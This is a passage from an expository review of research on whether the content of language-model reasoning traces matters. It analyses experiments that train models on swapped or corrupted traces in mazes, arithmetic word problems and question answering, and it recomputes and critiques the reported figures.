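| Narrow families of yes-or-no logic questions | Direct answers beat long proofs | Reasoning in hidden activations, or shortcuts |

Kambhampati's account best explains recall, which requires the least working out, though extra computation explains part of the benefit there too. It is weakest on long sequences of dependent steps, because if a cue contains no intermediate results, the model has to compute every step within a fixed number of layers. Difficult mathematics probably involves a mixture of the two, since it requires remembering the right theorem as well as carrying a calculation through.

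A model could also ignore its written steps on small problems and depend on them on large ones. A large model can easily track three cup shuffles within its layers, but it might not be able to track 3,000. If swapped traces work as filler, they should help only on problems small enough to solve without writing down intermediate results.

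## Training on wrong traces in mazes

The best-known experiment on swapped traces used mazes. In *Beyond Semantics*, Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find routes from a start to a goal. Some models learned from correct traces and others from traces that belonged to different mazes. Both kinds did far better than a model trained without traces, and the models with the wrong traces often did best. Kambhampati, a co-author, relies on this result more than any other when he argues that traces don't need to mean anything.

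The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published a revised version, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2026), with a certification that lets the authors present it at a major conference. Some scores changed a lot between the two versions, which affects how much the experiment can prove.

### A* search on a small grid

The traces record runs of A* (pronounced "A star"), a search algorithm from 1968 that finds a shortest route. For each cell *n* it discovers, A* computes

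f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g is the number of moves from the start and h is an estimate of the moves still needed. In these experiments, h is the horizontal distance to the goal plus the vertical distance, ignoring walls. A* keeps an open list of cells it has discovered but not yet explored, and it always explores the one with the lowest f next. Explored cells go on a closed list.

Here is a maze with nine cells, where S is the start, G is the goal and # is a wall:

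```
. # #
. . .
S # G
```

Cells have coordinates (column, row), counted from 0 at the bottom left, so S is (0, 0) and G is (2, 0). In the trace, "create" puts a cell on the open list and "close" moves it to the closed list. The first two numbers are the coordinates, and the numbers after each "c" are g and h.

| Trace | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| create 0 0 c0 c2 | The start goes on the open list, with f = 0 + 2 = 2 |
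| close 0 0 c0 c2 | A* explores the start |
| create 0 1 c1 c3 | Its only free neighbor is the cell above, with f = 4 |
| close 0 1 c1 c3 | A* explores that cell |
| create 0 2 c2 c4 | One neighbor is the top left cell, with f = 6 |
| create 1 1 c2 c2 | The other is the center cell, with f = 4 |
| close 1 1 c2 c2 | A* explores the center, because its f is lower |
| create 2 1 c3 c1 | The next cell to the right has f = 4 |
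| close 2 1 c3 c1 | A* explores it |
| create 2 0 c4 c0 | The goal has f = 4 |
| close 2 0 c4 c0 | A* reaches the goal and stops |

The plan is then up, right, right, down. A* never explores the top left cell, because it reaches the goal before exploring any cell with f = 6.

This format comes from Searchformer, a family of models that Lehnert and colleagues trained in 2024 to write an A* trace and then a plan. They reported that Searchformer became "more optimal" than A* because it learned to write shorter traces. Its successor, Dualformer, was trained on traces with some steps deleted and beat models trained on full traces. Stechly and colleagues point out that this earlier work measured only the final answers, so nobody knew whether the traces were valid or whether their validity mattered.

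### Checking the traces

A program can replay a trace of this kind line by line, keeping its own open and closed lists. The checker in *Beyond Semantics* rejects a trace if any line is malformed, moves into a wall or to a non-adjacent cell, closes a cell that isn't on the open list, or closes a cell twice. It also rejects traces that never reach the goal and, in the journal version, traces that don't match the plan that follows.

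A single error makes an entire trace invalid. Suppose a model solves the small maze but leaves out "create 2 1 c3 c1". The next line then closes a cell that isn't on the open list, so the checker rejects the trace, even though the other lines still lead to the goal and the plan is right. The researchers record only the first error in each trace because one mistake can cause many others. This is a sensible way to count errors, but it means that "invalid" covers everything from one missing line to a trace about a different maze.

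The models use the architecture of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model. The researchers cut its vocabulary to 944 tokens, which left about 380 million parameters, and started training from random weights, so the models learned only from mazes. For the main experiments, each model trained on 500,000 mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. One learned to write only the plan, and another learned to write the correct A* trace before the plan. For a third, the researchers shuffled the traces among the mazes, so that each example had a maze, an A* trace from a different maze, and the correct plan for the original maze.

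A plan counts as correct if every move is legal and the last one ends at the goal. It doesn't have to be the shortest plan.

The researchers generated mazes in five ways, which let them test a model on kinds it had never seen:

- **Wilson** mazes come from random walks with the loops removed. They have exactly one route between any two cells.
- **Kruskal** mazes also have no loops, but they have more short dead ends.
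- **Depth-first** mazes have no loops and many long corridors.
- **Drunkard's Walk** mazes look like caves, with open chambers and loops.
- **Searchformer-style** mazes have walls in 30–50% of the cells, placed at random, and also allow loops.

### How the swapped traces scored

On new Wilson mazes, the model trained only on plans solved 10.0%, the model trained on correct traces solved 79.9%, and the model trained on swapped traces solved 83.3%. None of the traces this last model wrote were valid. It had learned to write a well-formed search of some other maze before answering.

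The gap was much larger for models trained on Searchformer-style mazes. The table shows how they did on all five kinds.

| Test mazes | Correct traces: plans solved | Correct traces: share of right plans with a valid trace | Swapped traces: plans solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Searchformer-style (as in training) | 56.2% | 81.1% | 89.1% |
| Drunkard's Walk | 62.1% | 85.2% | 95.4% |
| Wilson | 40.8% | 89.0% | 45.8% |
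| Kruskal | 44.6% | 93.0% | 51.0% |
| Depth-first | 19.9% | 85.4% | 29.0% |

The swapped model leads by about 33 points on the two kinds of maze with loops and by 5 to 9 points on the kinds without them. In a maze with loops, many plans reach the goal, so a model can make a poor choice at a junction and still get there, whereas in a maze without loops it has to turn back.

A second pair of models, trained from different random starting values, gave similar results. On Searchformer-style mazes the correct-trace model solved 64.9% and the swapped model 86.8%, and the swapped model again led on all five kinds of maze. Shuffling the traces in a different way also changed little (86.4% instead of 89.1%). The appendix's trace validity figures for the second run are probably shares of all answers, although they are labeled as shares of the correct plans. The appendix lists 42.6% for Wilson mazes,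 down from 89.0% in the first run, with similar or larger drops on some other kinds. But each second-run figure is just below the model's accuracy, which was 43.3% on Wilson mazes. If the figures are shares of all answers, about 98% of the correct Wilson plans had valid traces.

Whether swapped traces beat correct ones depends a lot on the training run, as the paper's two versions show. In the 2025 version, with 500,000 Wilson mazes, the model trained on correct traces scored 31.9% and the one trained on swapped traces scored 70.3%. The researchers suggested that trace correctness could be an "albatross". But the correct-trace model did worse than one trained on a tenth as many mazes (50.1%), which suggests that something went wrong in its training. In the journal version, the models trained for longer, and the swapped-trace model's lead shrank from 38 points to about 3.

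The result reversed for Searchformer-style mazes. In the 2025 version, models trained on 50,000 of these mazes solved 47.0% with correct traces and 23.4% with swapped ones. With ten times as many mazes and a new training run, the model trained on swapped traces solved far more than the one trained on correct traces. This may be because a model that can't get the route from its trace has to learn another way to find it, which takes more examples. But the training settings also changed, so the larger number of mazes may not fully explain the reversal.

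The 2025 version also tested Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. On longer puzzles, the model trained only on solutions scored 18.1%, compared with 1.1% for the model trained on correct traces and 2.3% for the one trained on swapped traces. Both kinds of trace evidently hurt performance, so the small difference between them means little. The journal version adds a test on harder mazes, but only for the correct-trace model, so it doesn't show whether the swapped-trace model would do as well on them.

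### How closely valid traces and right plans go together

When the model trained on correct Wilson traces solved a new Wilson maze, its trace was valid 97.7% of the time. Fewer than 2% of all its answers combined a correct plan with an invalid trace. Kambhampati and colleagues cite the maze experiments as showing "only a loose correlation" between valid traces and correct plans, which is a poor description of the results on familiar mazes.

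The link is weaker on unfamiliar mazes. In the 2025 version, a model trained on 50,000 Wilson mazes solved 2.5% of the Drunkard's Walk mazes, and only 4.0% of those successes, about one maze in the thousand tested, had a valid trace. The model solved 30.8% of the depth-first mazes, and 82.1% of those successes had valid traces.

The share of right plans with valid traces also doesn't show how often the model succeeds after an invalid trace. The journal version has enough figures to estimate this for the correct-trace model in the table. Across the five kinds of maze, 39.7% of its traces passed the checker and it solved 44.7% of the mazes. About 38.7% of all its answers had both a valid trace and a right plan. So it was right about 97% of the time when its trace was valid and about 10% of the time when its trace was invalid.

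This strong correlation doesn't prove that the errors caused the failures, since a difficult maze could cause both a bad trace and a bad plan, and a garbled output may never have reached a plan. The checker also requires the plan to match the trace, so a valid trace is unlikely to occur with a wrong plan. But a reader who checked this model's traces would have learned a great deal about which plans to trust.

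The researchers' breakdown of errors also suggests a reason why swapped traces did better. Malformed lines were the most common fault in the correct-trace model's outputs, at 31.1%, compared with 4.5% for the swapped model. A model that has learned to search the maze it is given must produce an unusually long or strange trace when the maze is unusual, while the swapped model can always write an ordinary-looking trace because its trace doesn't have to fit the maze. Across the five kinds of maze, the swapped model solved about 17 percentage points more than the correct-trace model, which is smaller than the difference of about 27 points in malformed outputs. Formatting failures could therefore account for the whole lead, although the figures don't show how many of the malformed outputs would otherwise have ended in a correct plan.

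Another 6.7% of the correct-trace model's outputs contained a proper A* search followed by a plan that didn't match it. These are the clearest cases of the model's plan not following from its own trace. In 39.7% of its outputs, the search was proper and the plan matched it, so the plan matched about 86% of the proper searches.

Stechly and colleagues also ran their checker on the original Searchformer models, which have between 15 million and 175 million parameters. Models of every size produced a significant number of correct plans with invalid traces. This makes it less likely that the invalid traces come from a quirk of the Qwen architecture or of the group's own training.

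### Mixing correct and swapped traces

The researchers also trained models on mixtures of correct and swapped traces, using 50,000 Wilson mazes. The model solved 64.7% of new Wilson mazes with a quarter of the traces swapped, 61.8% with half swapped, and 60.0% with three quarters swapped. Kambhampati and colleagues report that accuracy is high when all traces are correct or all are swapped, and lower in between. They infer that models may benefit from a consistent pattern in the training data, whatever the traces mean.

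But it's hard to say how the mixture is inconsistent unless the content of the traces matters. Every trace in it, correct or swapped, is a proper A* search in the same format. The only difference is whether the trace is about the maze in the question. If the model made no use of that difference, swapping half the traces should have been no worse than swapping all of them.

A simpler explanation is that the two kinds of training teach different skills. A model trained on correct traces can learn to copy the route from its trace, while one trained on swapped traces has to learn another way to find it. A model trained on a mixture needs both skills, gets fewer examples of each, and has to learn when to use each.

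The validity figures fit this explanation. In the half-swapped model, 81.2% of the right plans had valid traces, although only half of its training traces were relevant to their mazes. If the model wrote relevant traces in about half its attempts, as in its training data, then nearly all of those attempts succeeded, compared with about 23% of the others. If the other two models also wrote relevant traces about as often as their training data did, their attempts with relevant traces succeeded more often too (73% against 39% with a quarter of the traces swapped, and 73% against 56% with three quarters swapped). The paper doesn't report how often the models wrote each kind of trace, so these success rates are rough estimates.

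The size of the dip is also uncertain. In the 2025 version, unmixed models trained on 50,000 Wilson mazes scored 50.1% and 51.6%, lower than any of the mixtures. The dip therefore depends on the models retrained for the journal version, and changing the training settings can evidently move the scores by as much as the dip.

### Reinforcement learning on top

Commercial reasoning models go through reinforcement learning after learning to imitate traces, so the researchers added this stage. They used GRPO, the algorithm used to train DeepSeek-R1, with 16 attempts per maze and a reward that depended only on the plan.

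The model trained on correct Searchformer-style traces went from solving 56.2% of such mazes to 89.1%, but the share of its correct plans with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. As a share of all answers, correct plans with valid traces fell from about 46% to 39%, while those with invalid traces rose from 11% to 50%.

The kind of error changed too. Across the five kinds of maze, malformed lines fell from 31.1% of outputs to 21.7%, while attempts to close a cell that wasn't on the open list rose from 18.0% to 40.2%. A model makes this error if it skips a "create" line, as in the small maze above. So it may have learned to skip some bookkeeping while still following the right cells. It may also have begun to close cells that have nothing to do with the route. The checker counts both as the same error, but only the second would suggest that the content of the trace had stopped mattering.

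The share of all outputs with a valid trace doesn't always fall. It rose slightly, from 42.6% to 47.8%, for the model trained on correct Wilson traces. On Wilson mazes, it rose for some mixed models and fell for others.

| Training traces swapped | Solved before | Right plans with a valid trace before | Solved after | Right plans with a valid trace after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A quarter | 64.7% | 84.9% | 82.5% | 91.9% |
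| Half | 61.8% | 81.2% | 87.9% | 73.6% |
| Three quarters | 60.0% | 30.3% | 91.2% | 13.2% |

Reinforcement learning made valid traces more common in the model that had seen mostly correct ones, and rarer in the model that had seen mostly swapped ones. We would expect this if an outcome reward strengthens whichever method already works best for a model. All three models improved a lot. These results better support Kambhampati's claim that such training doesn't guarantee valid traces than any claim that it destroys them.

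### A larger, pretrained model

In an appendix to the journal version, the researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B-base, a model about 20 times larger that had already been trained on ordinary text. They wrote the A* traces as English sentences ("Adding Node with coordinates…") and fine-tuned the model on 50,000 Wilson mazes.

| Test mazes | Before fine-tuning | Plans only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
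| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wilson | 1.3% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Kruskal | 1.5% | 98.5% | 99.9% | 98.2% |
| Depth-first | 1.3% | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% |
| Drunkard's Walk | 14.5% | 61.5% | 53.4% | 38.1% |
| Searchformer-style | 0.2% | 0.2% | 6.0% | 0.7% |

The model trained on swapped traces did far better than the original model, and Stechly and colleagues say these preliminary results suggest that their findings can carry over to pretrained models. But the model trained only on plans improved just as much, so the swapped traces don't explain the improvement. On four of the five kinds of maze, the model trained on swapped traces did slightly or much worse than the one trained without traces.

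Correct traces beat swapped ones on all five test sets. On depth-first mazes, they raised accuracy by 21 points over training on plans alone, and every correct plan came with a valid trace. This is nearly the opposite of the result in the small models. The researchers note that Qwen's earlier training may have included maze problems, so it may have needed to learn only the answer format, which would explain the high scores without traces. If so, the Wilson and Kruskal results are weak evidence about traces of either kind, but the depth-first results are still evidence that a trace's content matters.

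### Whether the meaning of a trace matters

Surprisingly, the small-model experiments show that a model can gain more than 70 points from training with traces that contain no information about the maze it has to solve. Traces can therefore help without spelling out the solution. This doesn't mean that a model trained on correct traces ignores their content, and irrelevant traces could help in at least two ways.

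The tokens of a swapped trace could serve as filler. A network could solve a 30 × 30 maze in few dependent steps by joining short stretches of route in pairs, as with the cup shuffles. Ten rounds of joining would be enough even for a route through all 900 cells. The model's 24 layers might allow that many rounds, and the thousands of positions in a swapped trace would give it room to store the results, much as dots did for the models that Pfau and colleagues and Brauer and colleagues studied.

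Some research on mazes makes hidden computation of this kind plausible. According to a review of earlier work in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026), transformers trained on mazes can use the activations at a single token to represent how a maze's cells connect. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026), networks with only 6.82 million parameters solve about 94% of a set of hard 30 × 30 mazes. These networks run the same layers repeatedly and write no trace, so a network can solve mazes of this size without one if it has another way to do enough steps.

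Swapped traces could also help during training. A swapped trace is a real A* search of a different maze. To predict its next line, a model has to learn which cells are adjacent, how the costs add up and which open cell comes next, all of which could help it find routes. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) reports a similar benefit for models trained to find shortest paths, which coped better with larger problems if they also learned, as a separate task, to write out a depth-first search. In arithmetic and text tasks, unrelated extra training didn't help, so the benefit didn't come just from seeing longer examples.

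These explanations lead to different predictions. If a swapped trace is only filler, a model trained with equally long rows of dots in place of traces should do about as well. If swapped traces teach the model about search, the model trained on dots should do worse, and the model trained on swapped traces might keep some of its skill when it has to answer without writing a trace. Shuffling the tokens within each trace would also help distinguish the explanations, because it would keep the trace's length and vocabulary but destroy the search it records.

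*Beyond Semantics* swapped traces only in the training data. A direct test of the model trained on correct traces would replace its trace with a valid search of another maze just before it writes the plan. If the model takes its route from the trace, the plan should then go through walls.

Either explanation could account for how the scaffold that Kambhampati and colleagues speculate about would work. The comparison with retrieval cues fits less well, because a search of an unrelated maze contains no hint about the right route, and these models had no stored English reasoning to retrieve.

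Kambhampati and colleagues also cite Dualformer, which was trained on search traces with some steps deleted, as evidence that wrong traces can improve performance. But deleting steps doesn't make the remaining ones wrong. They still concern the right maze and may contain the route. Dualformer therefore shows that a model can do without complete traces, but it provides little evidence about the effect of irrelevant ones.

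The other obvious objection is that a 380-million-parameter network trained only on mazes may work very differently from a commercial model trained on a large share of the internet. Stechly and colleagues reply that such experiments are only practical on small models, because nobody can mechanically check the pages of English that DeepSeek-R1 writes and outsiders can't see its training data. They compare their models to biology's model organisms. This is a good reason to study small models, but biologists also have to check that findings in mice hold in people, and the Qwen3-8B results suggest that the main finding here may not hold in larger models.

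Independent groups could settle much of this by repeating the maze experiments with dots and with replaced traces. The closest follow-up, by Puduppully and colleagues, shares two authors with *Beyond Semantics*. It tested swapped traces on school word problems instead of mazes, and the traces stopped helping once the problems got long.

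## Training on wrong traces in word problems and in pretrained models

Training the small maze models on traces from other mazes helped about as much as training them on correct traces, and sometimes more. In September 2026, Puduppully and colleagues, including Kambhampati, trained models on irrelevant traces for school word problems and found that these traces didn't help at all.

The problems come from iGSM, the benchmark behind the manatee example. The models use the GPT-2 architecture, with 12 layers and 124 million parameters, and started from random weights. Each trained on about 51 million problems that a program generated during training, so it rarely saw the same problem twice. The models differed only in the trace between the problem and the answer.

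A problem's difficulty is the number of operations needed to solve it. Writing down a given number, copying a quantity and combining two quantities each count as one operation, so the manatee problem has five. Training problems had at most 15 operations, and test problems had up to 23. The researchers checked traces with the program that compares every line with the quantities the problem requires.

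Because the arithmetic is modulo 23, a random guess is right about 4% of the time. But a single 0 in a chain of multiplications makes every later result 0, so a model that always answers 0 would score about 15%.

| Traces in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 10 | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| None | 87.6% | 58.2% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |
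| Swapped | 81.7% | 36.6% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6% | 95.4% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| First 50% scrambled | 93.5% | 90.7% | 42.9% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| All scrambled | 66.6% | 12.9% | 4.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% |

The swapped model scored 81.7%, below the 87.6% for a model that wrote no trace. More than half of the problems in that first column have five operations or fewer, and a network of this size can nearly always solve those directly. The swapped model did worse than the model without traces at every length from 5 to 15 operations. Beyond the training range, both scored little better than a model that always answers 0. Correct traces, by contrast, raised accuracy by 74 points at 15 operations.

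If irrelevant traces worked as filler, they should have helped on problems of about 10 operations, where the model without traces had plenty of room to improve. They may have been too short. The paper prints two of the swapped model's outputs, for problems about shark bones and the animals in a newt enclosure, and both contain nearly the same three lines about canned peas and canned broth. The training traces were unrelated to the problems and the model always picked the most probable next token, so it may have produced a stock trace whatever the problem. However, the researchers also trained a model on swapped traces with the same number of operations as the correct ones, and it did no better (81.4% overall and 19.2% at 15 operations).

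### Scrambling part of the trace

The researchers scrambled traces by shuffling the tokens in the first sentences of each one. Scrambling 10% of the sentences did not hurt performance, even on problems longer than those in training. But in a 15-operation problem, 10% is only one or two sentences. The model without traces could do four operations without writing them out, and a model can probably make up for one or two scrambled sentences in the same way.

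The result for 30% is more surprising, because at 15 operations this model scored 74.9%, three times the score of the model without traces. It seems to extract values from the scrambled part of the trace. In one sample, two of its readable lines use B = 13 and K = 22, which are the correct values for two quantities in the scrambled part, and it gets the right answer. In another, it uses 5 where the correct value is 19, does every later calculation correctly and gets the wrong answer.

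None of these models wrote a valid trace, and Puduppully and colleagues conclude that a trace can be useful without being valid. This is true by their definition of validity, but their checker rejects any trace that contains a scrambled sentence, even if most of the trace is a sound derivation. When they scrambled every sentence, the model did much worse than the one without traces.

### Right answers after invalid traces

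The model trained on correct traces also wrote invalid ones. The share of its correct answers that came with invalid traces rose from 0.5% on problems with 15 operations to 31.6% on problems with 23. The researchers take this as a sign that the correctness of an answer is less closely linked to the validity of its trace on unfamiliar problems. The researchers' counts can also be used to calculate how often the model was right after valid and invalid traces.

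| Operations | Traces that were invalid | Right after a valid trace | Right after an invalid trace | Right answers with an invalid trace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 1.2% | 99.5% | 41% (20 of 49) | 0.5% |
| 20 | 19.8% | 96.0% | 31.6% | 7.5% |
| 21 | 29.1% | 96.0% | 33.3% | 12.5% |
| 22 | 43.3% | 93.9% | 33.5% | 21.4% |
| 23 | 57.6% | 93.7% | 31.8% | 31.6% |

From 20 to 23 operations, the share of invalid traces that led to a right answer stayed at about a third. So the last column rises because the model makes more mistakes in its traces. The rise doesn't show that the answers depend less on the traces.

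Most of the wrong steps were harmless by luck. At 23 operations, 750 right answers had invalid traces. In 377 of these traces, the first fault was a step that used the wrong quantity. In 234 of those, the wrong quantity or the step's result happened to have the right value, like the A that replaced Q in the manatee trace. In another 119, the model later multiplied the wrong value by 0. Such luck would probably be rarer with larger numbers and fewer zeros. Nearly all of the other 373 invalid traces contained a line that the checker couldn't parse, such as one where the model wrote a capital U after defining a lowercase u.

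The errors could still mislead a reader, because about half of the 750 traces had correct arithmetic and defined every symbol before using it. A reader would notice the errors in those traces only by comparing each line with the problem.

How often right answers come with invalid traces is also uncertain, because Puduppully and colleagues' models are weaker than the originals. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced iGSM in *Physics of Language Models* and reported that 76.8% of their model's outputs at 23 operations had both a right answer and a valid trace. Puduppully and colleagues got 39.7% with the same recipe. Chance alone probably doesn't explain this 37-point gap, since two of their own runs differed by only about ten points in accuracy. In the original model, at most 23% of right answers could have had invalid traces, and the true share was probably much lower.

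### Whether short traces show planning

Ye and colleagues argued that their models plan, because the models' traces almost never include a quantity the question doesn't need. A model that leaves out the walruses in the manatee problem seems to have identified which quantities matter before writing about them.

But the training traces also left out everything unnecessary, so the models may have learned to do this from them. To test this, Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that compute every quantity in the problem. On 15-operation problems, the model computed about 2.5 unneeded quantities per trace, which was nearly all of the unneeded quantities in the problem. The models therefore leave out unneeded quantities only when their training data does.

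A second model had short traces for only a tenth of its training problems, and its behavior fits the planning claim better. It wrote traces with no unneeded quantities for 74% of the 15-operation problems. In 38% of these problems every quantity was needed, but in the rest the model still left out all the unneeded ones about 58% of the time. One likely reason is that a needed quantity can come next in both short and long training traces, while an unneeded one can come next only in long traces. A model that picks the most probable line will therefore favor needed quantities, but to do so it has to distinguish them from unneeded ones.

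The researchers also noticed that every training question asks about the last quantity in the chain, which nothing else depends on. A model could ignore the question and compute the quantities in order until the last one. They therefore kept the text of each problem and changed the question. In the manatee problem, the new question could ask for the salivary glands per manatee, which makes both totals of organs unnecessary.

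When the question was changed, the share of traces with unneeded quantities rose from 0.4% to 3.7% among 20-operation problems that the model got right, and from 1.3% to 9.6% in a version with more distracting sentences. Most of these quantities were steps toward the original question, so the model does tend to compute to the end. Puduppully and colleagues reasonably conclude that short traces can't be distinguished from planning unless the question is changed. But even after the change, more than 90% of the traces contained nothing unneeded, which would be very unlikely if the model ignored the question.

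Ye and colleagues have better evidence from inside the network. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from the model's activations whether a quantity is needed. Before the model had written anything, the probe was right at least about 95% of the time on ordinary problems from the same family. When the question moved and the model computed something unneeded, the probe had usually misclassified that quantity as needed. A probe can find information that a model never uses, but the matching mistakes suggest that this model did use it. The newer paper examines only what an outsider can learn from traces, so it does not weaken this evidence.

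### Wrong numbers and broken order in a larger model

All these models learned from one kind of artificial problem. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) (not the Li and colleagues who studied sequences of shuffles) used a pretrained model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They took 4,618 correct mathematical outputs from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, altered the traces, and trained a separate copy of Qwen on each altered version. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of competition and olympiad problems.

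| Training data | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| No further training | 54.2% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces that end in a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| Sentences with words like "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All steps in random order | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving the written solution | 49.5% |
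| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

(The paper's table lists 56.7% for the untrained model, but its four scores average 54.2%, a figure that also appears elsewhere in the paper.)

Li and colleagues conclude that models learn from the structure of a trace and that the content of individual steps hardly matters. Their result on order is convincing, because shuffling the steps removes most of the gain from training even though every step is kept. More than 92% of responses from the model trained on shuffled traces began with a phrase like "Alternatively" or "Wait", when there was nothing yet to reconsider.

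The evidence that content hardly matters is weaker. Suppose a training trace should contain a 7, and 70% of digits are random. The 7 survives 30% of the time and comes up by chance another 7% of the time, so it appears in 37% of cases, while each wrong digit appears in 7%. A model that learns these frequencies will still assign 7 by far the highest probability. When every digit is random, this signal disappears, and the model does far worse than before training. The experiment shows that models can tolerate a lot of random error, but it doesn't show that they can do without correct content.

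Traces that end in a wrong answer may also be mostly correct, since one mistake can make the answer wrong. Small differences in the table mean little, because one of the four tests, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, so a single extra solution raises the average by 0.8 points. Removing a fifth of the sentences with words like "wait" gave a lower score (62.3%) than removing all of them.

Replacing every step with steps from other problems is the closest match to swapping traces. It changes both order and content, so it can't show which matters more. But the resulting model did worse than the one trained on solutions alone, just as models trained on swapped traces did worse on word problems than those trained without traces.

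### Question answering with wrong facts

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, fine-tuned pretrained models to answer questions about a passage. One passage lists ten facts about Morus Hasratyan, mostly jobs, and the question is where Hasratyan worked while also working for Haigazian University in 1965–66. The answer is the History Museum of Armenia, where Hasratyan worked from 1964 to 1975. A correct trace contains the relation between the two periods ("during") and the relevant fact from the passage. For the wrong traces, the researchers used a wrong relation and a wrong fact but kept the right answer.

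The questions about overlapping periods come from the CoTemp QA dataset. MARCO contains real search queries with web passages, and bAbI contains simple stories that test deduction and counting.

| Questions and model | Trained on answers only | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoTemp QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
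| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

Training on wrong traces beat training on correct ones in three of the seven rows, so correct traces aren't always the better training material. But correct traces clearly beat training on answers alone in only one row, and the answers-only score in that row, 3.4%, is suspiciously low, since a smaller model reached 33.4% on the same questions. In most rows the traces weren't helping, so making them wrong can't reveal much about why traces help when they do. Many of these questions also take only one lookup, so a trace can add little.

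It's also unclear how inaccurate the wrong traces were. By the paper's measure, the models trained on them for CoTemp QA still found the right fact 57–75% of the time. For MARCO, the models trained on wrong traces found it more often than those trained on correct traces. Either some of the wrong traces contained the right fact, or the measure overcounts correct facts.

Bhambri and colleagues also ran a statistical test and concluded that correct traces and correct answers are independent. But they tested only models trained on wrong traces, where nobody would expect a link, and failing to find a link doesn't prove there is none.

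### Traces that train well and traces people can follow

The second half of the study compares traces on how well they train a model and how easy people find them to read. Using CoTemp QA, the researchers trained each of four models separately on DeepSeek-R1's raw traces, summaries of those traces, explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote afterwards, and the short correct traces described above. R1's raw traces gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models, and the short correct traces gave the lowest.

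One hundred people, in four groups of 25, then rated the traces on a scale from 1 to 5. Each group read one kind of trace for the same five questions.

| Rating | R1 traces | Summaries | Explanations | Short correct traces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I could follow each step without confusion | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| It helped me understand the model's conclusion | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
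| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

(The paper calls these medians, but whole-number ratings can't have a median of 3.46, so they are probably averages.)

The difference is too large to be chance. A companion paper by the same three researchers, *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), reports a Mann–Whitney statistic of 161 for the question about understanding the conclusion. Two groups of 25 readers form 625 pairs, so the reader of an R1 trace gave the higher rating in about 26% of pairs (161/625, with ties counted as half).

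Bhambri and colleagues infer that developers should choose traces for training and explanations for users separately. This is sensible, but the mismatch doesn't mean the traces that train best lack meaning. For a question about where else Stine Bosse worked while she was at TDC, R1's trace goes through nine other employers and compares the dates of each with the TDC job. The short trace gives only the result, the word "during" and two facts. R1's trace is tedious because it includes the date comparisons, which may be what the models learn from.

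Length could also explain much of the difference in ratings, since R1's traces were hundreds of words long and the short ones were two sentences. Readers still rated the clarity of R1's traces slightly above the middle of the scale. The study measured whether people felt they understood a trace, but not the other part of readability, which is whether they learned anything true from it.

### Why mazes and word problems might differ

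On the word problems and in the 32-billion-parameter model, training on irrelevant traces gave worse results than training without traces. The same was true for four of the five kinds of maze when Stechly and colleagues trained the pretrained Qwen3-8B. Their small maze models are the exception, and several things could explain why.

Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the word problems require more sequential steps. An unfamiliar maze has a different layout on the same 30 × 30 grid, while a harder word problem has a longer chain of dependent calculations. This fits the theory about what a network can compute in one pass, and it could explain why swapped traces fail on long word problems. Nobody has tested the suggestion directly, for example by training on small mazes and testing on much larger ones with both kinds of traces. The suggestion also doesn't explain why swapped traces were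 already worse than none at 5 operations.

Word problems and mazes also differ in the form of their answers. The answer to a word problem is a single number, so the model must finish its work before it answers. The answer to a maze is a list of moves, and the model can keep working as it writes them because each move records its progress. This could let a maze model succeed after a useless trace. But the form of the answer can't be the whole explanation, because the maze model trained without traces also wrote its moves one at a time and solved only 10.0% of mazes. Asking the maze models for only the length of the route would test how much the form of the answer matters.

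Maze traces are also much longer, often thousands of tokens, which gives a model more room for hidden computation. Training the word-problem model on traces with a matching number of operations partly tested this, and it didn't help. But those traces were still short compared with maze traces, and nobody has trained either kind of model on long rows of dots for comparison.

The amount of training data may also matter. The small maze models went through the same 500,000 mazes several times, while the word-problem models saw tens of millions of fresh problems. When examples are scarce, predicting a search of any maze might teach a model something useful about mazes in general. Swapped word-problem traces also contain many correct sums, but a model trained on 51 million problems may have had nothing left to learn from them. Training word-problem models on far fewer problems would test this,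 but no one has yet reported doing it.

Size alone is an unlikely explanation. Swapped traces hurt at 124 million parameters, helped at 380 million, and mostly hurt again at 8 billion.

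## Whether the answer depends on the trace and whether the trace says so

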